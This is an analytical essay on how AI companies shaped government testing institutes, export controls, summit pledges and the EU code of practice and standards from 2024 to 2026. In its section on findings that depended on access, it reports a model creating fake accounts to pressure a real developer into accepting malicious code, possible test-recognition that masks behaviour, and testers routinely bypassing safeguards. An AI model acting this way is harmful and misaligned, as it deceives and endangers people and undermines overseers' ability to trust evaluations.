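Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Most of its testing continued because it already prioritised chemical, biological and cyber risks. The government announced its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day. The timing suggests ministers wanted closer relations with AI companies, but there is no public evidence that a company asked for the narrower remit.

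On its first day, the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks now included testing for national security risks and looking for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems.

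The leading developers had wanted the American institute to survive. OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies and other organisations that asked Congress in October 2024 to give it a permanent legal basis. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the government could remake it as a single "front door" for AI companies, as part of a voluntary partnership that would also shield them from state laws. In June 2025, Lutnick described the renamed centre as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing.

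Governments therefore appear to have driven both changes, though OpenAI may have influenced the American body's new role. Lutnick also gave the centre the job of opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Of these changes, this one most clearly favours industry, because the body that tests American models must now also argue for their makers abroad.

### Export controls and the June 2026 order

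The companies lost some of their freedom to refuse in June 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies also had to design a process for developers to ask voluntarily whether an unreleased model was covered. Under that process, the government would get access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Conner (2026) notes in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

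Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and had restored them by 1 July with the government's approval. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

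From June, a developer that declined a government test risked losing its foreign customers, in addition to the bad publicity it had risked before. Trade law, rather than an AI safety law, had given the American government the power over releases that the two institutes lacked. Companies did not write these terms to suit themselves, since the two leading developers lost sales as a result.

Officials could abuse the new power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary and possibly retaliatory, because the company had been feuding with the administration over the military use of its models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how the administration did it. Officials with so much discretion could just as easily favour a company.

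Secrecy makes either kind of abuse hard to detect. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A small developer that has never read the terms cannot tell whether they suit its largest rivals.

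### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

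Ruberry (2026) wrote in the Semafor article *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had "declined to submit" Mythos 5.1, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer. Anthropic explained that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and did not criticise the company.

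Anthropic's explanation gained support on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's new Astra model around its release in early September. American officials may already have finished testing Astra, or they may have applied the policy unevenly.

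It is unclear from the reports when officials first made the request to Anthropic. The company may have been complying with it on 1 September, or may have decided on its own to hold the model back after its experience with export controls in June. Either way, Britain could not enforce Anthropic's promise of access.

The White House reversed its position in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that The Telegraph credited lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he warned that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told an MP in a written answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models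 prior to their deployment" (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). The answer does not mention Mythos 5.1 or give the number of models tested, so it does not show whether the institute received every important release that autumn.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in July that Britain needs a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). With such a regulator in place, Anthropic would have faced a British order in September to share the model and an American request to withhold it. The company could have responded by keeping the model out of Britain, so the order might not have led to a test.

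### The redacted METR report

Anthropic also decides how much the public can learn from the testers it invites in. In 2026 it gave METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, access to internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

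Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

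Byrne replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's argument about other developers is a good reason not to publish, since faster progress everywhere could increase the danger that METR was measuring. The argument is a much weaker reason to refuse a committee that promises confidentiality, unless the company expects a leak. Drug companies can't refuse in this way, because regulators can require their trial data before approving a product.

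Despite the redactions, METR published an unwelcome conclusion and said that important evidence had been removed. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Laffont and Tirole assume in their model that an agency can show Congress the evidence it finds, but METR cannot show Parliament the evidence it has seen.

### Findings that depended on access

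The best argument for close ties between the institutes and AI companies comes from the testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. A CEPA article reports that the British institute found more than a dozen flaws that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The article's author held a policy fellowship funded by Google, whose models the institute also tests, but the benefit it describes is clear. Independent researchers could have looked for the same flaws only after the model was public, when criminals could look for them too.

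Close ties have not kept the institute from publishing unfavourable findings. In 2024, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the American institute and found that testers could "routinely" get around the model's safeguards. In a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. The two disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. If the models recognised the tests, good results might be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

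The testers ran that experiment with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which an outsider could not have done. The experiment also shows a drawback of such access, since it reached someone who had not agreed to take part. The institute says no harm resulted. An institute that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would have had good reason not to disclose the episode.

These examples are evidence against strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no institute. They are less informative about weaker forms of influence, because the institute does not publish every result. The known successes may be typical, or they may be the cases that both sides were happy to disclose. For each test, the institute could publish when the model arrived, which versions the company supplied, how many serious problems the institute reported and how many the company fixed before launch. This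 would show which companies delivered models too late for a full test, without teaching anyone how to exploit a flaw.

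## Company pledges and later summits, 2024 to 2026

At Seoul, six months after Bletchley, the British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises from a larger group of companies. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

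Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework would set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would respond to them. The table summarises the promises, using the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policies.

| Subject | What each company promised | What it could decide for itself |
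|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To assess a model's risks before releasing it | Whether to assess them before and during training too |
| Thresholds | To define intolerable risks and check how close a model was to them | Where to set the thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate" |
| Safeguards | To explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
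| Stopping | Not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds | Whether a model had reached that point |
| Accountability | To assign responsibility and resources within the company | How its internal oversight worked |
| Openness | To report publicly on how it kept these promises | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |

The commitments were voluntary, with no penalties and no outside body assigned to check compliance. A company could change its approach if it published its reasons.

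Companies at least helped draft the commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, described them as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments. The press release names no drafter. The definition of frontier AI repeated the one Britain had used at Bletchley, which echoed the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Some signatories already had frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws".

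This is unusually direct evidence that a company intended its own policy to become a template for others. It is not evidence of harm, because the pledges asked more of most signatories than they were already doing. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international science report, welcomed the pledges but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The British government showed little interest in adding such measures. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the technology department was asked when it would push for mandatory commitments and answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But ministers had left an AI bill out of their programme six months earlier, so the pledges probably did not replace a law that Britain would otherwise have passed.

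### Which companies published frameworks

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were ten of the original 16 signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted 12 developers with frameworks in September 2026.

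Mistral seems to have faced few consequences for missing the deadline. In June 2026, 16 months after the frameworks were due, France invited executives from Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce to a working lunch with G7 leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the invitation as unprecedented. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) still advised Mistral to publish a framework.

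The frameworks that did appear were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company could have scored 54 per cent by copying the best practice among its competitors on every criterion.

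Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. The companies' weakness on thresholds is harder to excuse, because the Seoul text said it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Many frameworks relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, and every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

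In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. On safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Mistral an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are themselves prominent advocates on AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalised open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls, and that it was also dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what was safe for everyone. This argument is about how to make AI safe and does not explain why Mistral signed a promise to publish a framework and then did not do so.

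### Weakened promises

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a public commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter ones planned for future models, including protection against theft by state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

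Anthropic gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. It also argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers would take the lead.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it had looked. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, at first only in an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy, which Anthropic issued five months after Seoul, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.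 Banks that estimated their own risks under Basel II had a similar incentive to understate them.

On balance, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. The policy requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. But Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

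The Seoul text probably allowed the change. It let companies' approaches "evolve" if the companies explained why, and Anthropic gave a long explanation. A signatory could therefore give up the most important promise in the agreement without clearly violating the agreement's terms.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. If each company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the first to do so can free all the others to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies the same pressure and adds that companies have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions.

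Zhu measured how widespread such changes were by tracing individual commitments through 12 revisions at seven companies. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Even if every addition counts as a strengthening, those 230 make up nearly half of all the changes.

For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, Zhu checked whether the explanation disclosed each change. The explanations omitted 30 per cent of the material changes and identified another 34 per cent only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, despite the Seoul promise to give reasons. Claude, which is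 made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but Zhu published the quotations behind them.

These revisions now have legal consequences. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is unclear. Governments adopted the companies' template but let companies keep rewriting its contents, so a company can reduce its exposure to fines by making its framework vaguer.

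### The Paris summit

France gave the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, a much broader purpose. It co-hosted the summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The priorities in the final statement included serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

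Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain declined. US Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, DW reported. A British spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter before Bletchley, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

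France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector over the following years. According to Brookings, the French practice of seating the heads of leading companies beside heads of government began at this summit and was repeated at the G7 lunch in 2026.

### The New Delhi summit

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and recorded 600,000 participants. The figure is hard to compare with attendance at earlier summits because New Delhi also had a large exhibition. It was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation and the first held in a developing country. The organisers presented it as a way to democratise AI, and the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) gives some evidence for this, reporting that organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America took part in a way they had not before.

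Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, praised the summit's open attendance but pointed out that civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of major technology companies attended. She also noted that the dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

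Alanoca and Okolo draw on this and on a study of the agenda by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, to argue that industry set much of the tone. They found little room in the programme for questions about who holds power over AI and who benefits from it. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of universities. About 150 academics attended, compared with many hundreds of people from industry. Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a roundtable for chief executives but none for universities.

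Alanoca and Okolo call this corporate capture. They present strong evidence of unequal access. Their evidence is also consistent with concerns about agenda-setting, since company leaders' claims went unchallenged when critics were elsewhere. However, they do not identify a decision by the Indian government that companies changed.

### The move from safety to investment

Host governments' industrial aims are the best-supported explanation for the change in agenda. France used its summit to attract investment. India promoted the idea that "middle powers" could build their own AI instead of depending on a few foreign suppliers. Switzerland, the next host, wants to present itself as a research and innovation hub, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). Rishi Sunak had already combined safety with industrial aims in 2023.

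The change began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so American policy under him cannot have started it. The organisers of the Seoul summit in May 2024 dropped "safety" from its title and gave its leaders' session the theme of innovation and inclusivity. That week, the British government was already calling the French meeting the AI Action Summit. The new administration does explain the American refusal to sign in Paris, and probably some of the hostility to regulation there. It may also have influenced Britain's refusal, as Tennison suspected.

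Company lobbying is harder to assess. Modi's roundtable took place after India had chosen its theme, so it is not evidence that companies chose it. Better evidence would be a company's request to a host government, dated before the agenda was settled, that matched the final programme. The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic listed the "anti-regulatory political climate" among the obstacles to its own safety policy, though it had an interest in blaming politics for a promise it was dropping. At New Delhi the journalist Karen Hao argued that Sam Altman of OpenAI supports only cosmetic regulation that favours voluntary standards.

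Companies can also influence a host without asking for anything. A government that hopes for €109 billion in investment has a reason not to alarm investors with talk of binding rules. But it might have put growth first anyway, and the available evidence is not enough to tell whether the prospect of investment made a difference.

At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That work was unfinished in 2026, and companies were still setting their own thresholds.

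### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: using AI for prosperity and ensuring its use is trustworthy and safe. The government's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025 and does not come from an AI company.

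Groups outside industry have had some say in the planning. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combined written submissions from the public with the results of an invitation-only roundtable, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. In May 2026 the Swiss communications office also co-hosted an online workshop with the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as human rights groups. The workshop's more than 65 participants, from five regions, asked Switzerland to pay for civil society groups' travel and help them with visas. They also wanted a formal role in setting the agenda and an account of how the organisers had used their suggestions.

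Participants also proposed a public register of summit commitments, with a named owner and a timetable for each, as well as reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The governments set up nothing of this kind at Seoul, and non-profit groups ended up tracking which companies had published a framework.

According to the August announcement, a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The announcement sets no rules on who may attend the summit itself, offers no travel funding, and does not specify whether campaigners will join the sessions that company leaders attend.

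## The EU code of practice and AI standards, 2024 to 2026

The European Union wrote detailed rules for many of the same companies in these years and published several drafts of them. Its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Most of these companies are American. They usually develop one model for all their markets, so a test they run to satisfy the EU can affect customers everywhere.

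The Act states the companies' duties in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, and the law firm Paul Weiss notes that the code creates no new legal obligations. But the Act's duties are binding, so a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) explains that the code is meant to guide companies until standards bodies have written technical standards.

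### How the experts drafted the code

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international science report agreed at the Bletchley summit, and Marietje Schaake, who had warned at the time of that summit against capture by companies. About 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

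The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants sent written comments and attended online meetings. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the underlying rules applied from 2 August 2025, but that its AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

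Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, described these workshops using interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited.

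About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In their own meetings, they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants said the AI Office promised them minutes of the company workshops but never sent any. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

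The Commission denied the charge. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model developers could attend. The Commission could have made a better defence by citing the AI Act, which gives developers a direct part in drafting the code and other groups only a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

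The investigation also examined three organisations that the Commission hired to support the drafting. The French consultancy Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the Italian consultancy Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. These organisations arranged meetings and, according to participants, summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor who studies conflict-of-interest rules, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The ties are documented, but no one has shown that the organisations misrepresented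 a comment in their summaries.

### Changes between the drafts

Readers can check what companies gained by comparing the published drafts. The table tracks three provisions across them. The provision on discrimination applied only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four risks every signatory must assess, though companies must look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
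| Training data obtained from others | Companies check it for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Copyright infringement by users or models | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards against infringing output, and a ban in the terms of use |

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination, in papers they sent to national governments. They had also objected that the copyright measures would make them prove their own compliance. The third draft included much of what they wanted on both subjects. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything from the Bletchley summit, because the drafts show the text before and after the companies' requests.

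The companies also argued that the second draft went beyond the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model. Much weaker models can discriminate too, so the drafters may have moved discrimination off the compulsory list because this argument convinced them. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the drafters had earlier judged that discrimination could qualify. Current and former EU lawmakers wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that the third draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary", Fortune (2025) reported.

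The third draft also dropped numerical performance indicators, although the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says it sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

Other company requests failed. A non-profit representative involved in the drafting said the industry had resisted outside evaluation of models. The final code nevertheless requires developers of the most capable models to have independent evaluators test them, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This requirement goes further than the Seoul commitments, which left such choices to companies. The final code also restored some of the copyright protection that the third draft had removed. The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the US government had reportedly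 urged the Commission to pause the AI Act.

Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Their account fits the third draft's treatment of discrimination fairly well, but not the final changes on copyright. The final code also obliges companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, although the companies decide which are serious enough to count as systemic.

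### Which companies signed

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer signed, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the experts who drafted the code did not simply accept the industry's terms.

But companies had leverage throughout the drafting because the code needed their signatures. One civil society participant predicted that it would be "a joke" if they stayed away, so the drafters had reason to offer them enough to sign. The Commission could reduce that leverage by credibly threatening to make the code binding, which the Act allows through a further legal act. Companies would then have less to gain by refusing to sign.

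The code may also have left a gap on energy use. The Act requires developers to record the energy they use to develop a model, but the code allegedly makes exceptions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026. The inquiry ended in October, when the Ombudsman urged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

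### Who sits on the AI standards committee

Harmonised standards spell out the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts. Systems that meet the standards are legally presumed to comply with those rules, and most providers can assess their own systems for compliance. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards and left out ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

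JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is responsible for the AI standards. The two bodies do not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
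| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the count. The Commission put the full membership at more than 200, so the count missed many people. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work online.

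In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later, in its reply to an Ombudsman inquiry, it cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two statements may describe much the same committee. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were counted as independents, industry's share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who is paying them, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate.

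Headcounts also don't show how the committee works. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join several of them through its local offices. One expert described people from seven countries who made the same point and turned out to have "the same line manager". A Microsoft employee led the Irish delegation. An official on one national committee said about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

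Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups receive EU money to take part in standards work. They have some influence even without a vote. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness.

### The dispute over an international standard

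The clearest attempt to steer the committee concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Microsoft employee who had edited it also edited the corresponding European document. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text.

The AI Act covers the dangers a product poses to people's health, safety or rights, whereas the international standard covers risks to the organisation that uses it. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, under the standard's approach, a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own "opportunity and profit". The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled that the standard did not meet the Act's requirements.

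The Commission could do this because it had its own experts. Seven officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all its draft standards. The Commission had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which also has staff on JTC 21, to assess earlier standards, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself. The companies' proposal failed on the merits, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

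### Late standards and a later law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that none was ready for official use and that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" instead, but had no plans to do so at that stage. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and her co-author Shaw favour common specifications for politically contentious digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

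The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because companies would not have the standards in time, and the European Parliament adopted the change in June 2026. The main group of high-risk systems now has until 2 December 2027, and others have until August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The duties for the main group remain, but the public will wait at least 16 months longer for protection.

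Some people on the committee suspected that large companies had deliberately delayed the work to keep it at the international level. They offered no document showing this, and the task was unusually difficult because no earlier harmonised standard had covered fundamental rights. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had compared the proposed amendments to EU digital law with companies' lobbying positions and found close matches. These matches are weaker evidence of industry influence than the code's successive drafts, because the Commission was already committed to cutting regulation. The delay did not satisfy all critics of the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

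### Secrecy in JTC 21

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations made public. The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that draft standards are not yet law and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Even the trade unions' newsletter on the committee, the ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), has to refer readers to their national standards body for details.

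The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and would review the standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness. Researchers could use 3GPP's public attendance records to test whether large companies had an unfair advantage in winning chairs, but no one can run the same test for JTC 21.

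### Independent chairs and published drafts

The code's chairs did not let the companies it would cover draft it, whereas company employees edit some of the AI standards. Keeping the companies out of the drafting probably helped the requirement for outside evaluation survive. The companies still had influence over the chairs, because the code needed the companies' signatures.

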